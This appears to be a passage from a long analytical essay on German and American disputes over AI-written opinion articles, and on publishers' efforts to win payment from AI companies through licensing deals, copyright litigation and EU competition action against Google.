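The argument about AI-written articles became a public quarrel in June 2026, beginning with Mario Voigt, the Christian Democratic premier of the German state of Thuringia. FragDenStaat, a freedom-of-information group, had examined his speeches and articles for signs of AI. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), which had printed a guest article under his name, asked his office whether AI had written it. The office replied in general terms that AI was part of everyday work in a modern organisation in 2026. The newspaper then withdrew the article, as von Eisenhart Rothe (2026) reported on 10 June in *»FAZ« löscht Gastbeitrag von Mario Voigt wegen KI-Verdacht*.

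It is less clear how much of the text was machine-written. An analysis tool put the share at 100 percent, but such figures are only estimates. The figure also appears in an AI-generated summary at the top of Die Zeit's own report, with a notice that such summaries may contain errors. *Text ohne Autor* (Fromm, 2026) describes the article as partly AI-generated.

Döpfner replied on Friday 12 June with an opinion piece under his name in Welt, one of his own newspapers. He had told an AI to write a polemic against the FAZ, and he said the machine had written 100 percent of the piece. In it he mocked the deletion as a "post-moral crusade" and a "desperate attempt from the stagecoach-lobby to ban the automobile". Fromm points out that the AI came from Google, the company Döpfner used to fight. The FAZ was also an odd target, since it gave him his first job and printed both of his long attacks on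 Google. Deutschlandfunk's *Döpfner verteidigt KI-Gebrauch in politischen Texten* (2026) reported his defence of AI in political writing the same morning.

A more serious case became public the same day. The Berlin daily Tagesspiegel relieved Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, its former editor-in-chief, of his duties because he had let AI write commentaries without telling anyone, according to taz's *Ex-„Tagesspiegel“-Chefredakteur wegen KI-Nutzung beurlaubt* (2026). Casdorff apologised and said he had made a huge mistake. Three days later the FAZ's Sunday edition took down a guest article by Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister, and the business daily Handelsblatt had already acted over one of his texts, according to Kammer's *FAS nimmt Gastbeitrag von Digitalminister offline* (2026).

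### Who answers for a text, and what readers should know

A person who signs an article is responsible for it, including any falsehoods, whatever tool wrote it. A good argument doesn't become worse because software drafted it. The Press Council similarly holds newsrooms fully responsible for everything they publish, including machine-generated material. It considers a duty to label AI-generated texts unnecessary because it judges complaints the same way regardless of who or what wrote the article.

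Politicians also rarely write all their own articles. Grimberg (2026), in *Nehmt den Boomern das Internet weg*, suggests that many texts would need a notice that aides or press officers may have written parts of them. It is not obvious why readers who accept an unnamed speechwriter should object to an unnamed chatbot. A writer in Jungle World (2026), a left-wing Berlin weekly, goes further and calls the demand for authenticity populist, because people who make it judge whether the person behind a text is genuine when they should judge whether the text is true and well argued.

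Voigt may have a problem by that test, too. Jungle World reports that FragDenStaat also questioned quotations attributed to three scientists in a guest article that the FAZ published under his name in August 2025. Invented quotations would be a good reason to withdraw an article, whoever or whatever wrote it. OECD's *AI-Generated Content Causes Misinformation and Media Scandal in Germany* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes an opinion piece with fabricated quotes that was written entirely by Google's Gemini and published under a prominent name. That sounds like Döpfner's piece, but the entry doesn't name the author and is itself AI-generated, so it isn't good enough evidence against him.

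Katzenberger is more concerned about the effect on readers than about errors. She argues that people buy a newspaper partly for the expertise and outlook of particular writers, so if AI writes opinion pieces without disclosure, the public "could well see that as deception". Commentaries help people form their own opinions, but an AI has no values, political position or sense of responsibility. She was speaking about Casdorff, whose case she considers especially serious. Readers know that a premier has a staff, but they expect columnists to give their own judgement.

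Döpfner said that a machine had written his polemic, so her objection does not apply to it in the same way, and his stunt does not answer her. He showed that an openly AI-written article can be published without deceiving people, which few of his opponents need to deny. But he chose to defend the conduct of Voigt's office, which had avoided a direct question about AI.

His principles seem to favour disclosure. At ARC he asked publishers to be open about their values so that readers know where a newspaper stands, and he said journalism could not be neutral because human beings make it. Readers who want to know a commentator's values have at least as much reason to want to know whether he wrote the commentary. In the 2023 memo he had listed original commentary among the things that would keep human journalists in business. He could reply that the opinion in Welt was his, since he chose the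 target and the line of attack and left only the wording to the machine. But then it matters how much the author contributed, and readers can't learn that from a byline alone.

A general duty to label AI use would be clumsy. Journalists now use AI as casually as a spell-checker, and Katzenberger admits that the line between support and authorship is blurring. If every article carried a notice that AI may have helped, readers would soon ignore it. Katzenberger wants guest authors to disclose whether and how they used AI, and newsrooms to decide which uses they allow and when to label them. The Tagesspiegel has a usable standard for commentary, which requires authors to remain responsible for judgement, weighing information and the way a piece is written. Under that standard, a columnist could use AI to check grammar without a label, but could not have it produce the column.

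The Press Council's position does not settle cases like Casdorff's. It censured Business Insider for naming an author who did not exist, and that byline was false whether or not AI labels are compulsory. Casdorff put his own name to his columns. He might pass if the only test is whether someone takes responsibility for the text, though he says he should have disclosed the use of AI.

The comparison with speechwriters also fails when many people use the same few products. An aide writes for one politician and can explain what a sentence was supposed to mean, while a single model can draft articles for thousands of politicians and editors. Any slant in the model would appear in all those articles under different names. Döpfner has warned since 2014 about the power of a few technology firms over what people read. Widespread undisclosed use of their models in opinion pages would add to that power,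 and readers would have no way of noticing.

The commercial case for openness is even stronger for news reporting. Antonia Eichenauer, a media researcher, argues in Leibniz-HBI's *What Can and Is AI Allowed to Do?* (2026) that trust suffers when audiences feel they have been given AI text without being told. Journalists will therefore have to show that they did their own research and saw events for themselves. Döpfner made a similar point to CNN in 2023, saying AI would free reporters "to go out and watch and describe reality". Readers will pay extra for that only if they can believe that the person describing an experience was there, which was not the case with Business Insider's lonely mother.

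## What Döpfner wants from lawmakers and AI companies

Döpfner made his most detailed proposal in June 2023, at the Cannes Lions advertising festival. He wanted AI companies to show which intellectual property they had automatically copied from websites, so that publishers would not have to prove it. The companies would then pay according to how much they had used, as in the music industry. BestMediaInfo's *Transatlantic cooperation of world democracies is a better way* reports that he also wanted democracies to agree on roughly the same AI rules instead of each regulating alone. He said these democracies together produce 69 percent of the world's economic output.

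Leadership Matters, an American radio programme that interviewed Döpfner, lists him as a board member of Warner Music Group and Netflix, both of which also have a stake in copyright.

Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, thinks this kind of disclosure duty can't work. In Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), he criticizes a California bill that would make AI developers list the registered copyrighted works in their training data. He points out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against, and he expects the bill to entrench the largest AI companies. This is a good objection to making developers establish the legal status of every photograph and blog post, but it is weaker against Döpfner's version, because a company that crawls a newspaper's site can record the address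 and count the pages.

Payment by quantity is harder to defend given Döpfner's own views. A music service can count how often people play a song, but the number of articles in a training set is a poor measure of what each was worth. A publisher with a thousand rewritten agency reports would earn more than one that spent a year on a single investigation, even though Döpfner thinks machines should do the rewriting. Counting how often a chatbot uses an article in its answers would be closer to the music model.

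### The deal with OpenAI

Six months later, Döpfner obtained payment without waiting for lawmakers. Axel Springer and OpenAI announced a licensing deal on 13 December 2023. In *Sam Altman's OpenAI agrees to pay German media giant Axel Springer*, Confino (2023) described it as one of the first deals in which an AI developer pays a media company.

OpenAI is allowed to train its models on Axel Springer's articles and to give ChatGPT users summaries of selected articles, including some paywalled ones. In return, it pays Axel Springer, names and links to the original articles, and supports the publisher's own AI products. OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023) gives neither the price nor the duration of the deal. The Decoder's *Axel Springer and OpenAI license agreement is worth tens of millions* (2023) puts its value at tens of millions of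 euros a year. Even €20 million a year would equal about 8 percent of Axel Springer's adjusted operating profit for 2025, though less than 1 percent of its revenue.

Döpfner explained his reasons in London in April 2024, when a delegate asked why he had made a pact with the devil. He had fought for 15 years for the EU copyright reform of 2019, which helped publishers in some countries get money from Google. But publishers could not negotiate collectively, and then language models put those gains at risk. Ponsford reports him saying that it was smarter to establish the principle of payment through a contract, which took two months, than through another three to five years of lawsuits and regulatory debate. He cared more about payment for new stories than about payment for training, which might be a short-term gain.

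His estimate of the delay was realistic. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft the month he signed, and almost three years later it is still waiting for a ruling on the main issue. He was also right to value new stories more, because AI companies still need reporting on new events after they have trained on old articles.

However, OpenAI's contract with Axel Springer does not entitle small newspapers to payment or oblige other AI companies to pay. The Decoder also suggested that the money could silence Axel Springer as a critic. That has not happened. Döpfner published his essay about AI and democracy four months later, though it mainly criticized Google.

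### A new kind of copyright

In that essay, as Heise summarises it, Döpfner said that either AI platforms pay properly for intellectual work or politicians will protect it like physical property. He told the London audience that "copyright as we know it" would not be enough and that publishers would be lost unless they acted together. He had not settled on a replacement. According to *Axel Springer CEO on OpenAI deal* (2024), it could be a new copyright law or a different legal instrument.

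In February 2025, Döpfner compared AI companies' copying to stealing a car from a showroom and again called for "a new form of copyright". He was speaking in a Business Insider (2025) video with the publication's editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, who noted at the start that he was one of her bosses.

The car is a poor comparison because a dealer who loses a car can't sell it, while a publisher still has the article after someone copies it. The harm comes later, if readers accept the copy and stop paying for the original. Newspapers also rely on gaps in copyright to quote from books, speeches and leaked documents without asking, and to retell facts that rivals uncovered. If intellectual property had the same protection as a car, Bild would need permission for much of what it prints. Döpfner needs a narrower rule that stops commercial substitutes but leaves quotation and facts free.

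He also told Heller that democracies should form a trade alliance to keep autocracies in check. He argued that whoever leads in AI will lead economically and eventually politically, and he thought China would probably take the lead sooner or later. On Leadership Matters, he proposed that the United States and the European Union drop tariffs on each other's goods and invite other democracies to join. The members would then threaten China and other autocracies with very high tariffs unless those countries traded on equal terms. He proposed no AI rules for the alliance, so it is connected to AI regulation mainly because the same countries would take part in both.

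Döpfner doesn't say who would set the price, which exceptions would remain, or who would write and enforce the shared rules. He also doesn't ask for any specific protection for elections, such as a requirement that bots identify themselves or a limit on chatbots recommending candidates. He told Heller that having no rules at all would end catastrophically, and gave intellectual property as his example.

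### Sulzberger's alternative

A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, has been more combative. In June 2026 he told a congress of news publishers in Marseille that AI companies had committed "a brazen theft of intellectual property". In *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, he advised publishers to defend their rights, make deals carefully, lobby lawmakers and join forces with other creative industries.

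He was also more specific about legislation. He wants lawmakers to reinforce existing copyright protection, make bots identify themselves and limit their ability to copy sites without permission. AI companies would have to disclose when and how they use journalism, and would be legally responsible for defamatory content their products generate. Unlike Döpfner's demands, this last one deals directly with false answers, because it would give AI companies a financial reason to check what their chatbots say about people. It would not cover errors that defame nobody, such as a wrong polling date.

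The two men disagree about current law. Sulzberger says AI companies are violating it, while Döpfner says copyright in its present form will not protect publishers. Döpfner may be right, but it is awkward for a publisher to say so while others are arguing the opposite in court.

The two positions overlap in practice, since the Times has also signed licensing deals and Döpfner said in London that lawsuits and deals could both contribute to a good outcome. A publisher that makes a deal first gets paid while its readers are leaving for chatbots, and it avoids the risk of losing in court. The Times had spent more than $20 million on its lawsuit by June 2026, which most publishers could not afford.

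Sulzberger's best argument for fighting is that publishers negotiate from a weak position when AI companies have already taken their articles and intend to use them anyway. A court victory could strengthen the claims of all publishers, including those no AI company has approached. He also warns that AI companies publicise their deals while arguing in court that they owe publishers nothing. The links that come with a deal may be worth little. He cites a study in which AI models referred readers to websites at a rate 96 percent lower than Google search.

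Making deals with AI companies made sense for Axel Springer, but its bargaining position depends partly on other people's lawsuits. An AI company has more reason to pay if a court might otherwise find it liable, so Döpfner benefits from the $20 million that Sulzberger's New York Times has spent on such lawsuits.

### American courts

Fair use is the American legal doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without consent or payment. Judges weigh four factors, and arguments about AI have centred on whether the copier turned the work into something new ("transformative use") and whether the copying harms the market for the original. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported on 5 November that the courts had not settled whether AI training is fair use.

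In June 2025 two judges in California ruled for AI companies on training, but neither ruling was a complete victory. One held that Anthropic could train on books but not build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then settled with authors for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in American history, according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh 'Fair Use'* (2026). The other judge thought training on books would usually not be fair use, but Meta won because of what Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, calls "poor lawyering" by the plaintiffs.

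The publisher Thomson Reuters won the first appeals ruling, on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on memos that contractors wrote using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The appeals court held that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair use, because it served a very similar purpose and Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. The opinion, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, treats the dispute as "an ordinary copyright case" and notes that Ross's software was not generative. It only returned passages from existing judgments. But lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested almost immediately in other AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw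 Content Fight*.

The lower court's reasoning in the Ross case may also help news publishers. The court held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough to count against Ross, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. Axel Springer's deal is evidence that AI companies will pay for news articles, so Döpfner may have helped the Times by signing with OpenAI, which the newspaper is suing. OpenAI can answer that this argument is circular, because it would owe a fee for training only if the training were not fair use.

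The Times case is now one of several grouped suits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September the parties asked Stein to decide on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers say the companies copied without a licence to make competing products. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the investigative newsroom ProPublica and the economist Joseph Stiglitz among the publishers' supporters. The American Library Association supports OpenAI and Microsoft, so the publishers' opponents are not only technology firms.

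Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes growing agreement among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which is OpenAI's best hope. The publishers' case looks stronger when a chatbot answers questions about the day's news, because it then competes with the newspaper much as Ross did with Westlaw. This is also the use Döpfner most wants to be paid for. Stein's decision will matter to many other claimants, since ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) counted 139 American copyright suits against AI companies by the end of August.

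### European action against Google

On copyright, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This provides some of the disclosure Döpfner asked for in Cannes but gives publishers no right to payment.

The European Commission is dealing with payment through competition law. In December 2025 it began investigating whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in its search engine, without paying properly or letting publishers refuse. Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation". The Commission has no deadline, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. A publisher could block all of Google's crawlers or none, and blocking them all removed its site from search results, according to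 heise online's *EU opens proceedings against Google*. Döpfner had complained of much the same choice in 2014.

Google has since given publishers a way to opt out of its AI features. The Commission has asked publishers whether they plan to use it, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Even a real opt-out may not help a publisher much if Google can write a similar answer from a rival's articles.

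In July 2026 the European Commission made two other decisions under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest platforms. It ordered Google to share search data and open its Android phone software to competing AI services, Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reports. A week later it found that Google Search ranks Alphabet's own services, such as shopping and flights, more favourably than others (European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026)). Such favouritism was one of Döpfner's main complaints in 2014. Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026) reports that the fine was €460 million, or 0.13 percent of Alphabet's turnover, and that the finding does not cover AI Overviews.

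The Commission fined Google a total of €890 million that day, despite Donald Trump's threats to protect American technology firms, according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump's threats* (2026). Europe and the United States are far from adopting the joint rules Döpfner proposed in Cannes.

### Whether payment would protect democracy

Paying publishers could keep reporters in work, but it would not stop deliberate disinformation. It might even increase the concentration of power, because OpenAI can afford contracts with many publishers more easily than a new competitor can. The Commission's order on search data addresses that concentration directly, but it would not bring publishers any money, and it could draw more readers away from news sites by helping rival chatbots.

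Individual deals also favour large publishers. Sulzberger says AI models use the work of many smaller news organisations that have received no offer, and that the vast majority of publishers expect no significant income from AI platforms. Local newspapers could therefore keep closing while Axel Springer and the Times collect fees. Döpfner's Cannes proposal would be fairer to small publishers, because they could receive the same rate per article as large ones. But it would not require publishers to spend the money on journalists, and Axel Springer and OpenAI announced no such commitment.

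Döpfner's best reply is that without revenue there will be no reporting to protect. Sulzberger cites estimates that the United States has lost 75 percent of its journalists and more than 3,000 newspapers in two decades, and says public corruption rises where local news organisations fail. Most of those two decades came before ChatGPT's release, so AI companies can't be responsible for most of the loss, but their payments could help prevent further losses.

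Based on public deals, Sulzberger estimates that less than 0.5% of American private investment in AI goes to the people and companies whose work the models use. He puts that investment at nearly $350 billion for 2025, so books, music, film and news together would receive less than $1.75 billion. The New York Times alone spent more than $2 billion on its journalism that year.
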